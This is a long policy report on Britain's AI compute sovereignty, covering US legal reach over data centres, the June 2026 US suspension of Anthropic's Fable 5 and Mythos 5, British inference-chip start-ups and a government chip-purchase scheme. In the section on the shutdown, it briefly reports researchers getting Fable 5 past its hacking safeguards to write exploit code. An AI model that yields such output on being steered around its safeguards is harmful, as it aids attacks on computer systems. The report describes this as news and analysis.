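A country can control AI compute in one respect and depend on foreigners in another, according to *AI Compute Sovereignty* by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. The paper examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. It covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. Most countries fall short even on territory. The researchers found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 33 countries, and only 24 of those had the equipment for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

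Britain's control also depends on whose laws apply to the company that runs the machine, who makes the chips, and who controls the models. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses a framework that treats models as a separate part of sovereign AI, alongside compute, data and rules. It also treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers.

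The legal test is the least obvious, because a government has authority over what happens on its territory but can also claim authority over its own companies abroad. Both the British and American governments can therefore claim authority over an American company's data centre in Britain. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, those run by American companies made up 56% of investment.

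The US government may have a legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. This includes the roughly 54% located in the United States and 48% of the remaining 46%. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, data collection stopped in 2024, and the operator could not be identified for 36% of the investment. A legal claim is also weaker than control, because the US might need the operating company's cooperation or an agreement with the host country.

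The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. In June 2025, the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. He said no, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). In March 2026, a British minister said his department had made no central assessment of what the act means for UK government data.

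American companies now sell "sovereign" cloud services that keep data and computing inside the customer's country or region. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, found that sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control but often change a customer's dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it. A customer may know where its data is held and still rely on a company that must obey the US government.

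### How three machines compare

The table applies the six tests to an American cloud company's data centre in Britain, to Isambard-AI, and to a future British supercomputer with British-designed chips. It assumes that a British organisation will run the future machine.

| Test | American cloud data centre in Britain | Isambard-AI in Bristol | Supercomputer with British-designed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
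| Where does it stand? | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| Who owns and runs it? | An American company | A British university, with public funding | A British organisation |
| Whose law reaches the operator? | British and American | British | British |
| Who designed the main AI chips? | Usually an American company | Nvidia, an American company | British companies, at least in part |
| Who makes the chips? | Foreign foundries | Foreign foundries | Very likely foreign foundries |
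| Who controls the models? | The developer or the customer, depending on the model | Whoever holds a copy that can run there | Whoever holds a copy that can run there |

Isambard-AI already passes the first three tests, even though it runs on about 5,400 Nvidia "superchips", each combining a CPU with a GPU. The university can decide who gets time on the machine, and researchers can install their own models. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) centres its definition on this kind of operational control, which it describes as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them.

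If the United States stopped selling AI chips to Britain, Isambard-AI would keep running, but Britain would have trouble getting spare parts and software updates, and eventually a replacement. British-designed chips would help with the replacement by giving Britain another supplier. However, they would still be made in foreign factories, and US export rules can cover some chips made abroad with American technology.

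Britain would gain more control by moving from an American cloud to Isambard-AI than by replacing Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips with British ones. A British chip industry could bring jobs and bargaining power, but Britain doesn't need one to run its own AI computers.

### What ministers mean by sovereignty

The government doesn't aim to pass all six tests. In an April speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said sovereignty meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in areas of national importance. She said Britain would gain leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner" to other countries. The hardware plan takes the same approach. The government says it will not try to "replicate every part of global supply chains" and will keep buying from established foreign companies.

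In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then the AI minister, gave a parliamentary committee a more practical definition of sovereignty, which was having enough strategic leverage to guarantee continued access to the things AI needs. He said Britain should secure enough of the critical inputs, especially advanced chips, buy them from several suppliers so that it can bargain, and ultimately "build British". The £750m supercomputer would add to the country's stock of chips, while the money for start-ups could produce new suppliers.

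Leverage depends on what the other side would lose by cutting Britain off. Arm is Britain's strongest potential source of leverage, although its foreign ownership makes it harder for ministers to use in negotiations. Fractile and OLIX could provide leverage only if they made something that large American companies want and can't easily get elsewhere.

Oliver Ilott, the department's director general for AI, had a different reason for wanting British hardware. He thought investments such as the hardware plan would give Britain international influence. He also said at a London Tech Week panel that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models, according to the University of Bristol. Easier deployment could bring better AI to Britain sooner, but it would also increase the number of organisations that rely on models from abroad.

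### Do five companies control 70% of AI compute?

Kendall said at London Tech Week that five companies control 70% of AI compute, but she didn't name the companies or give a source. She had also used the figure in April, when she said the share had risen from "around 60% a year ago".

The figure almost certainly comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns AI chips. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter rounds these figures to about two-thirds and about 60%. Kendall was right about the current share, but the increase took nearly two years.

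Epoch measures chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on their top speed at a common type of AI calculation. It counts chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but does not cover every owner.

Epoch's figures also don't establish control, because they measure ownership. Cloud companies rent out much of their computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for theirs. The owner decides whom to rent to and at what price, but the customer usually decides which model to train or run. The big companies also use some chips they don't own, as Epoch AI points out, so ownership figures can overstate or understate their control.

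All five companies are American, which may matter more to Britain than the exact percentage. Narayan played this down in a written answer to Parliament, saying the government saw the problem "less as an issue of dependence on any single country" than as reliance on narrow supply chains. However, a single country did cause the problem in June 2026.

### How Anthropic's models disappeared in June 2026

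Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the second day of London Tech Week. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped check Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

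At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models would stay available.

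The order's legal basis was export control, which governments normally use for goods such as weapons and advanced chips. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) cites legal commentators who say no government had used export controls on a live AI service before.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and several explanations soon emerged:

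- **A way around the safeguards.** Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the administration.
- **Suspected Chinese access.** An unnamed source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos.
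- **Foreign intelligence services.** Reuters saw the letter, in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised the risk of the models reaching intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

Anthropic said the government had overreacted. In its own tests, older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the result would not settle the suspicion about China.

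Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

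Starmer's government asked for a British exemption over the weekend, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* added that US officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. Both articles relied on the Telegraph's source for the refusal. The European Union had also just secured an offer of access to Mythos, and lost it within days.

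The US government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Mythos users outside the United States had to wait while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government.

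Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the interim the company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised US officials earlier access to its most powerful future models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. None of these published commitments guaranteed that allies would keep their access next time.

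The order was also not an isolated case. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request.

### Would British computers have made a difference?

Andy Hazell, who works with Isambard-AI's users at the University of Bristol, called the shutdown "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". The shutdown was a good argument for having alternatives to American models, but a much weaker one for British chips.

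To run a model, a computer needs its weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic keeps the weights of Fable 5 private, so British engineers could not have run it however many British chips they had. The shutdown would also have applied to a copy that Anthropic was running in a London data centre, because the order depended on who the users were, and Anthropic had to obey it wherever the computers were.

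A British computer would have helped anyone using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. The developer can stop releasing new versions but can't take back existing copies. A company running such a model on its own servers, or a researcher running one on Isambard-AI, could have kept working throughout June. In both cases, Nvidia chips would have worked as well as British ones.

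Most users would have had to accept a less capable model, though it might still have been useful. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among those that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. British customers could also have switched to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 without any British hardware. They lost access to the best models for less than three weeks, while most commercial AI continued as normal. Domestic compute would be far more valuable if a future order covered every American model.

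Britain may also get a model of its own. Cosine, which the Sovereign AI programme supports, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, with delivery planned for late 2026. BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are among the organisations helping to shape it. If it is good enough, they could use it without needing a foreign company's permission.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think Britain cannot realistically compete directly with American and Chinese developers. They recommend running the most advanced models on local computers and negotiating guarantees of access between governments. But a company such as Anthropic would first have to hand over a copy of its model, and the US government could treat that as an export too. A guarantee would help only if the US government honoured it during a security scare.

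Open-weight models also have a political weakness. Many of the best are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their domestic use. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if the US asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both Britain's main supply of AI and its backup. Organisations that had already downloaded a model could still run it, but doing so might break British rules.

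### Is more independence worth the price?

Critics of digital sovereignty doubt that the United States would deliberately cut off an ally. Matthias Bauer, director of the European Centre for International Political Economy, was "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would use a digital "kill switch" against Europe or Britain. The June order does not quite prove him wrong, because it covered only two new models, applied to every foreign country and ended quickly. But Britain still lost access, and an accidental cut-off can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

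American suppliers have tried to reassure customers. Amazon Web Services and Palantir have repeatedly told Britain that they are separate from the US government, according to PoliticsHome. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services. Anthropic strongly disagreed with the order it received but obeyed it the same evening, and a court case might well have lasted longer than the shutdown.

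In 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but the case showed that US policy could interrupt an ordinary office service.

British-designed chips would still be made in foreign factories, so a crisis in Taiwan could stop deliveries from both Nvidia and British designers. Supporters can fairly argue that a second designer would still help if the US restricted Nvidia's exports or if Nvidia served its biggest customers first. A computer built with British chips could also pass most of the tests of sovereignty but go unused because it lacked software, while researchers waited for time on Nvidia machines.

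The cost objection is harder to answer. Tech Policy Press, discussing a proposed European law on cloud computing and AI, notes that protecting sensitive work from foreign laws means higher costs and, for a time, less capable technology. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a pound spent on basic cyber security for critical infrastructure protects Britain more than a pound spent on training an advanced model. They also note that Europe thought independence was worth the money when it built its Galileo satellite navigation system, because the United States might one day deny it GPS.

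The Tony Blair Institute suggests that countries choose which parts of AI to control, which to influence through rules and purchasing, and where to accept dependence on several suppliers. The British government is taking a similar approach. The best initial protection against another sudden shutdown would be British-run computers with tested backup models, which Britain can set up without waiting for a new chip. British chip design is a slower investment, and ministers have to justify it mainly by the industry and bargaining power it might create.

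Public money could also keep weak suppliers in business. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues against excluding suppliers because of their nationality, though it supports combining demand around capable providers in Europe. The British plan leaves room for foreign companies. Kendall said the government would spend the later £250m on novel chips "once the most successful versions have reached the market". If ministers keep to that, a British company with a poor chip should lose the sale. Their commitment will be tested if the best chip is foreign and a British start-up needs the order to survive.

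## What kind of chips is Britain betting on, and why?

The government is betting mainly on inference chips, which run trained AI models. A GPU generating an answer can spend most of its time waiting for data from memory, so a new design could generate answers much faster without doing arithmetic any faster. British start-ups have plausible ways to do this. But of the three companies that won the first contracts, only Lumai had a system customers could test by early December 2026, and the other two made the boldest speed claims.

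### Why a chatbot's speed depends on memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip multiplies and adds using the model's weights. A large model has far too many weights to fit on an ordinary processor, so the chip has to read them from separate memory again for every token.

A "dense" AI model uses all its weights to generate each token. If such a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, it takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). A chip that reads 4 terabytes (4,000 GB) a second can read the whole model about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57), so one user gets at most about 57 tokens a second, however fast the chip can calculate.

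The arithmetic takes much less time. Each weight needs about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 140 billion operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second could finish them in 0.14 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds, 125 times as long. 8VC, an investor in Fractile, gives the ratio as "a few hundred" in an older description of the company on its website.

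The 4 terabytes a second in the example is realistic. AI GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of each other beside the processor. One stack of the type in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs transfers 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second, and a next-generation stack more than 2, according to Sebastien Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair. Top GPUs have enough stacks to exceed 4 terabytes a second, but the same calculation determines their limit.

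Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, says the problem has been building for decades. He argues that chips have become about a million times faster in 25 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data, has grown only 40-fold (Stanciuc, 2026, *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*). The figure of 40 fits the ordinary memory modules in a PC. The HBM used in AI chips has improved much more, so the comparison exaggerates the gap for those chips, though the gap is real.

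### Why serving more people doesn't speed up each answer

Batching lets a chip serve many users each time it reads the weights. The chip fetches some weights, applies them to every user's text, then fetches the next ones. With 100 users, the chip in the example could produce 5,700 tokens a second, but each user would still get only 57, because the chip can't start on a user's next token until it has finished the one before.

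Batching makes AI much cheaper to run because each reading serves many users. In the example, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at about 125 users, and adding more slows everyone down. The chip also has to store and read a separate record of each conversation, so batching reaches a limit sooner when conversations are long.

A speed of 57 tokens a second is plenty for a person reading a chatbot's reply, but slow for an AI agent that writes a long chain of reasoning before it acts. SiliconANGLE's *British inference chip startup Fractile bags $220M to accelerate token consumption* (2026) reports that hard problems can now take tens of millions of tokens. Writing 10 million tokens one after another would take about two days at 57 a second, and less than five hours on a chip ten times faster. Fractile and OLIX want customers who run this kind of agent.

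When an AI model reads a prompt, the whole text is already available, so the chip can process thousands of tokens with one reading of the model's weights. Engineers call this stage "prefill" and the stage of writing the answer "decode". Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic and decode mostly on memory, which is a good reason to use different chips for them. The UK government expects the market to move from general-purpose GPUs towards such specialised chips, partly because electricity is limiting the growth of AI.

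### Faster memory, computing in memory, and light

Designers have to trade speed against capacity. HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit with one transistor and a capacitor that holds electric charge. SRAM uses six transistors per bit and takes up more space, but it usually sits on the processor, so data travels a shorter distance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the American company Cerebras fits 44 GB of SRAM on a chip the size of a silicon wafer. That is still too little for the 70 GB model in the example. Keeping a large model in SRAM therefore means spreading it over many chips.

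Another option is to do the arithmetic inside the memory, or right beside it, so the weights hardly move. This saves time and energy, but the arithmetic circuits take up space that could store more weights.

Light can carry data between chips and do some of the multiplication. An optical fibre can carry more than a terabit a second, about 100 times as much as a copper wire, according to an interview with another optical chip company in Physics World. But nobody has yet developed a practical optical memory for these machines, so the weights still have to come from electronic memory. The company expected to combine light and electronics for at least the next few decades.

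### What the five companies have built

| Company | What it is developing | What existed by December 2026 | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile | Inference chip with memory stacked on the processor | Prototypes | First chip planned for 2027 |
| OLIX | Inference chips connected by light | No product delivered to customers | First customers by the second half of 2027 |
| Lumai | Processor that multiplies with light | A server that runs models of up to 70 billion weights | Open for evaluation since April 2026 |
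| Oriole Networks | Optical switches between chips | A place in a public test programme | ARIA gives no product date |
| Callosum | Software that divides work among different chips | A place in a public test programme | ARIA gives no product date |

**Fractile** wants to combine the capacity of DRAM with speeds closer to SRAM. It stacks custom DRAM and the processor's logic, which shortens the distance data travels and leaves room for many more connections. The company says this gives "radically better bandwidth and speed than HBM", according to Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026). Heat could be a problem, because the logic produces a lot of it and DRAM holds data less reliably when hot.

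Fractile's chip design seems to have changed. Goodwin told Fortune (2024) that Fractile would store data next to the transistors that do the calculations. In May 2026 The Next Web (2026) described a chip that multiplies inside SRAM cells, but that same week Goodwin reportedly said the chip used neither HBM nor on-chip SRAM. The Next Web was probably describing an older version.

Fractile's claims have also become more modest. It originally aimed to run models 100 times faster than GPUs. The figure in investor materials was later 25 times, and by November 2026 Goodwin was saying "up to 10 times". The comparisons may not use the same GPU or model, so the lower figures don't prove that the chip got worse. A tenfold gain would still raise the speed in the example from 57 to 570 tokens a second. Fractile has not yet shown any of these gains in a production chip.

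**OLIX** is building a chip called DX-1 for decode. The model is stored in SRAM across many of these chips, each of which handles one part and passes its results to other chips over optical links. DX-1 is meant to be the first in a family, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) says each chip will specialise in a different part of a model's "thinking" process.

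OLIX says DX-1 can give each user more than 10,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion weights. To meet this very ambitious target with a dense model that uses one byte per weight, the system would have to read weights at an effective rate of 1,000 terabytes a second, 250 times the rate in the example. Each token would also have only a tenth of a millisecond to pass through the whole line of chips, so even tiny delays in the links between them would matter.

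OLIX also says the design works for models with 10 trillion weights or more. At one byte per weight, a 10-trillion-weight model would need 10 terabytes of SRAM, about as much as 227 of Cerebras's giant chips hold. That may be possible, but it would take a lot of silicon. These figures are OLIX's claims for the design, published before delivering a chip to a customer.

**Lumai**, a University of Oxford spin-out, uses light to do the multiplication itself. In this kind of processor, the brightness of a beam represents a number. The beam passes through an element that lets through a fraction of the light set by a second number, the weight. The light that emerges represents the product, and a detector adds up the light from many beams. Lumai sends the beams through open space instead of along channels in a chip. Harold reports in *Lumai’s free-space bet on optical inference* that the processor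 handles a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, or about 4.2 million multiplications, in one pass.

Lumai is aiming at prefill first. This makes sense because light speeds up the arithmetic but not the electronic memory, and in prefill the same weights can stay in place while many tokens pass through. Lumai suggests pairing its processor with a different chip for decode.

Customers can try Lumai's first server, Iris Nova, which runs versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The December contract is for Iris servers. Lumai (2026) claimed at the April launch that the Iris family would use up to 90% less energy than conventional systems.

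But Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* gives no measured tokens per second or energy per token for Nova. Its most impressive figure, up to 100 trillion operations a second per watt, is for the next two servers, Aura and Tetra, and it gives no release date for either. Operations per watt can also overstate an optical processor's efficiency. Customers need to know how much electricity the complete server uses per token, including its memory and the conversion between light and electronics.

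**Oriole Networks** is working on the connections between chips. Eight chips that each read an eighth of a model could in theory produce tokens eight times faster than one, but they have to keep exchanging results, and a slow network cancels much of the gain. A conventional switch turns incoming light into electrical signals to route the data, then turns it back into light. An optical switch redirects the light without converting it. Oriole's nanosecond switching is meant to be fast enough for chips that send short messages to many others.

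**Callosum**'s software divides work between chips. For example, it could have an optical processor process a prompt and a chip built for decode generate the response. The software would also have to move the record of the prompt, which can be several gigabytes, from the first chip to the second. If that takes too long, a single GPU would finish sooner. The planned supercomputer will need software like this to make good use of its different chips.

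Oriole and Callosum are partners in the Scaling Inference Lab, but ARIA's *Scaling Compute* reports no measurements for either. The Cabinet Office said in December 2026 that the lab was "already running real workloads on British hardware". It did not say whose hardware this was or how well it performed.

### What the government's science advisers recommended

Specialising in AI chips had official support nearly a year before the hardware plan. In July 2025, the Council for Science and Technology's *advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* said Britain was unlikely ever to catch up with the leaders by trying to do everything, and should invest in the parts of the industry with the most growth. The Council cited forecasts that the AI chip market would grow by about 30% a year until 2030, compared with 8% for semiconductors as a whole.

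The Council also saw a risk in filling British data centres with GPUs from a single company. It thought no supplier could keep 90% of the market and a 75% gross margin for ever, and wanted Britain to have a stake when the market opened up. It set a goal of 50 new AI chip products in five years, including products that foreign companies design in Britain, and made six recommendations:

- Train more chip designers, with more bursaries and a shared national university course.
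- Expand training in optoelectronics, the technology that connects light and electronics.
- Set clear objectives for the industry and coordinate civilian and military spending.
- Coordinate public investment from the first grant to large-scale production, and spend less on areas with less growth.
- Give small companies and academics quick, affordable access to facilities.
- Help start-ups get advanced technology from abroad, including through trade negotiations.

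The Council said Britain would need about 12,000 new chip designers over five years, with 7,000 for the existing industry and 5,000 for 50 new products at 100 people each. If a tenth of electronic engineering graduates went into chip design, they would supply only 4,500. eeNews Europe's *UK needs 7000 AI chip designers over the next five years* (2025) called the advice inconsistent and said it appeared to overlook several recent publications on semiconductor skills.

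Funding is just as hard to find. Based on the Council's estimates, designing and manufacturing 50 leading-edge chips would cost $7.5bn to $10bn. Some of the 50 products would be simpler and cheaper, but private investors would still have to pay for most of them.

The hardware plan follows much of the advice. It pays for more bursaries, promises a network of foreign manufacturers, and changes the role of the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, which the Council had said was not serving small chip companies well. But the plan's biggest intervention, buying the chips, was not one of the six recommendations.

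Nick McKeown, a computer scientist who led the advice, is a leading advocate of public support for British chip designers. In summer 2026 he joined the board of OLIX, which receives such support. The advice didn't mention OLIX, however, and named Fractile as its example of a British start-up.

### Why the bet could fail

Nvidia's software is a major obstacle for chip start-ups. Programmers have spent nearly two decades writing AI code for Nvidia's chips, and a customer who switches may have to adapt that code and find new bugs. A start-up therefore has to provide software that runs popular models with little extra work. According to the research firm Sacra, the American company Positron already sells a machine that it says can run every model of the most common type on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

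Better software also makes existing GPUs faster. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all while reading its weights only once. Sacra's *Software Shrinks Fractile Advantage* puts the gain at two to three times when the predictions are good. This would lift the GPU in the example from 57 tokens a second to between 114 and 171. A chip with very fast memory would gain less, because the method uses idle computing power and such a chip has less of it.

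British companies will also enter a crowded market late. Nvidia has launched an inference chip, the Groq 3, and Amazon and Google design theirs in-house. The American start-up Cerebras already sells its systems, and another, d-Matrix, began full production in June 2026, according to Sacra. D-Matrix also computes in memory and stacks memory in three dimensions, so the ideas behind Fractile are not unique to Britain. By the time Fractile and OLIX deliver their first chips, these rivals will have had at least several months to improve their products and sign up customers.

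AI models may also change faster than companies can design chips for them. The Canadian start-up Taalas gained speed by building one model directly into a chip, which reached 17,000 tokens a second (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). But the model was a small one from July 2024, already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip.

OLIX has avoided this problem by making chips that can run different models, but a more gradual change could still hurt the company. Many large models now use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces how much data a chip must read, but not how much memory it needs to store the model. If models keep growing this way, memory capacity will matter more, and Fractile's DRAM could be a better choice than OLIX's SRAM.

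Finally, chip designers need someone to make their chips, and the government acknowledges that small companies have trouble getting access to leading-edge manufacturing. Memory is scarce too, and Naji says manufacturers have moved towards HBM because it sells for three to four times the price of ordinary DRAM. OLIX's design needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, which should make it easier to produce in large numbers. Fractile avoids HBM but still needs custom DRAM, and a start-up may struggle to get a big memory maker's attention. SK Hynix, one of the big memory makers, has invested in Etched, an American competitor that makes chips only for inference, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*.

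## How does the government's advance purchase of chips work?

The British government has agreed to buy £146.8m of AI hardware from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, although Fractile and OLIX have not yet delivered a chip to a customer. Ministers call the deal an advance market commitment (AMC), which economists designed to encourage companies to make vaccines for poor countries. Judging by what the government has published, the deal is closer to an advance order from three chosen suppliers. The performance tests, the payment terms and the consequences if a chip fails do not appear to be public.

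### How the idea worked for vaccines

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster made the case for these promises in *Strong Medicine* (2004). A company has to spend heavily on a malaria vaccine before it knows whether the vaccine works. Most of the people who need it are poor, so the main buyers would be governments and aid agencies. Once the company has paid for the research, those buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. Companies expect this, so they work on other products.

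Kremer and Glennerster wanted donors to make a binding promise to buy a vaccine before companies did the research. The donors would specify what the vaccine had to do and how much they would pay for it. A company that succeeded could sell its vaccine at a price high enough to cover its research costs. If every company failed, the donors would pay nothing. They also wouldn't have to guess which company had the best idea, as they would with a research grant.

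Five governments and the Gates Foundation made this kind of commitment in 2009. They pledged $1.5bn, including $485m from Britain, for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Any manufacturer could take part if its vaccine met the published specification. The manufacturer had to offer doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, and the donors added $3.50 a dose until it had used up its share of the $1.5bn. That share depended on how much the manufacturer promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target of 200 million, so each qualified for 15% of the money, or $225m.

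*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reported that manufacturers had developed three vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already close to approval when the scheme began. The money mainly encouraged them to make enough doses for poor countries, so the case is weak evidence on whether a promise can bring about an invention. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that donors were overpaying two large companies. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified with a cheaper vaccine about ten years after the launch.

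AI chips differ from these vaccines because rich customers already want them. The British government is a small buyer in a huge market and has little power to force a chip designer's price down. A chip start-up's problem is that few customers want to be the first to rely on unproven hardware. If a public supercomputer runs a new chip successfully, other potential customers learn from the result without paying for it. This is a reasonable argument for spending public money on a first order, but a weaker one for copying the vaccine scheme in full.

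### How a promise can change a company's decision

Suppose a start-up needs £60m to develop a chip and has a 50% chance of making one that works. (These numbers are invented.) If the chip works, the company has a 40% chance of winning a large private customer, who would bring in £200m after manufacturing costs. The expected return is 0.5 × 0.4 × £200m = £40m. This is less than the £60m cost, so the company shouldn't build the chip.

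Now suppose the government promises to buy £80m of the chips if they pass a test. The chips cost £30m to make, which leaves the company with £50m. The chip has a 50% chance of working, so the promise adds £25m to the expected return and makes the project just worth doing. The project becomes much more attractive if a successful public installation also raises the chance of winning the private customer to 60%.

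| | No promise | Government promise | Promise that also helps win the private customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return from private sales | £40m | £40m | £60m |
| Expected return from the government | £0 | £25m | £25m |
| Development cost | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| Expected profit or loss | £20m loss | £5m profit | £25m profit |

If the chip fails, the company loses its £60m and the government pays nothing. A £20m grant would also have been enough for the company to expect to break even, but there would have been a 50% chance that the government spent it on a chip that didn't work. Grants can also attract companies with little faith in their own designs. A company that privately put its chance of success at 10% would still want the £20m, but the promise to buy would be worth only £5m to it.

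The promise doesn't provide the £60m, however, so the company still has to persuade investors to pay for development. The government may also make the promise to a company that doesn't need it. If the start-up had an 80% chance of winning the private customer, it would expect to earn £80m without any help, and the government's order would only increase its profit.

### From £100m to £146.8m

The scheme began in November 2025. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Narayan promised up to £100m to buy chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence. The government would buy them "once companies reach" a performance benchmark. This was close to the vaccine model, in which payment comes after success.

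In June 2026 the hardware plan raised the sum to £150m. The government said it would award the money "this summer". At the end of July, DSIT still described the purchase as "upcoming" and due that summer. Ministers announced the contracts on 6 December, more than three months after the end of August. They do not seem to have explained the delay, though the prime minister changed and DSIT was dissolved in the meantime.

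The contracts came to £3.2m less than the budget. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) noted that officials had not explained the difference or given a breakdown by company or a delivery timetable. The scheme also appears to have no public tender or award notice.

The only published performance standard is the UK government's statement that the scheme is for hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". This does not specify what the companies have to measure. OLIX emphasises the speed of each user's answer and Lumai emphasises energy use, so a test of either one could favour one company over the other. A chip can also answer a single user very quickly but cost too much to serve thousands of them.

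The date of the comparison matters too. If the companies have to beat the best GPUs of 2026, the government could end up buying chips that are outdated on arrival. If they have to beat the best hardware on sale at delivery, Nvidia can raise the standard by releasing better chips before then, and investors will value the government's promise less.

DSIT planned to switch on the first phase of the supercomputer, including these chips, in early 2028, so the companies would have to deliver in 2027 or very early 2028. Fractile and OLIX are both aiming for 2027 with their first chips. Neither has much time to correct a serious mistake, because making a new version of a chip usually takes months.

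The companies and their investors bear the cost of failure if the government pays only for hardware that passes the test, but taxpayers share that cost if it pays in stages as the companies finish a design or a prototype. Stage payments might be sensible for a small company, but they would make the contract partly a development grant. The November 2025 letter suggested that payment would depend on results, but ministers could have changed the terms before signing.

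### Is it really an advance market commitment?

The government defines an advance market commitment as a binding commitment based on "pre-agreed technical specifications". The chip contracts may meet that definition, but they lack some features that made the vaccine scheme unusual.

| Feature | Pneumococcal vaccines | British AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a product when the buyers committed? | Two vaccines were close to approval | Lumai had a server, but Fractile and OLIX had no finished product |
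| What does the product have to do? | Meet a published specification | Beat current hardware, with no published test |
| Who can earn the money? | Any manufacturer that qualifies, including latecomers | Three named companies |
| What is the price? | Published in advance | Not public |
| What do the buyers pay if a product fails? | Nothing | Not public |

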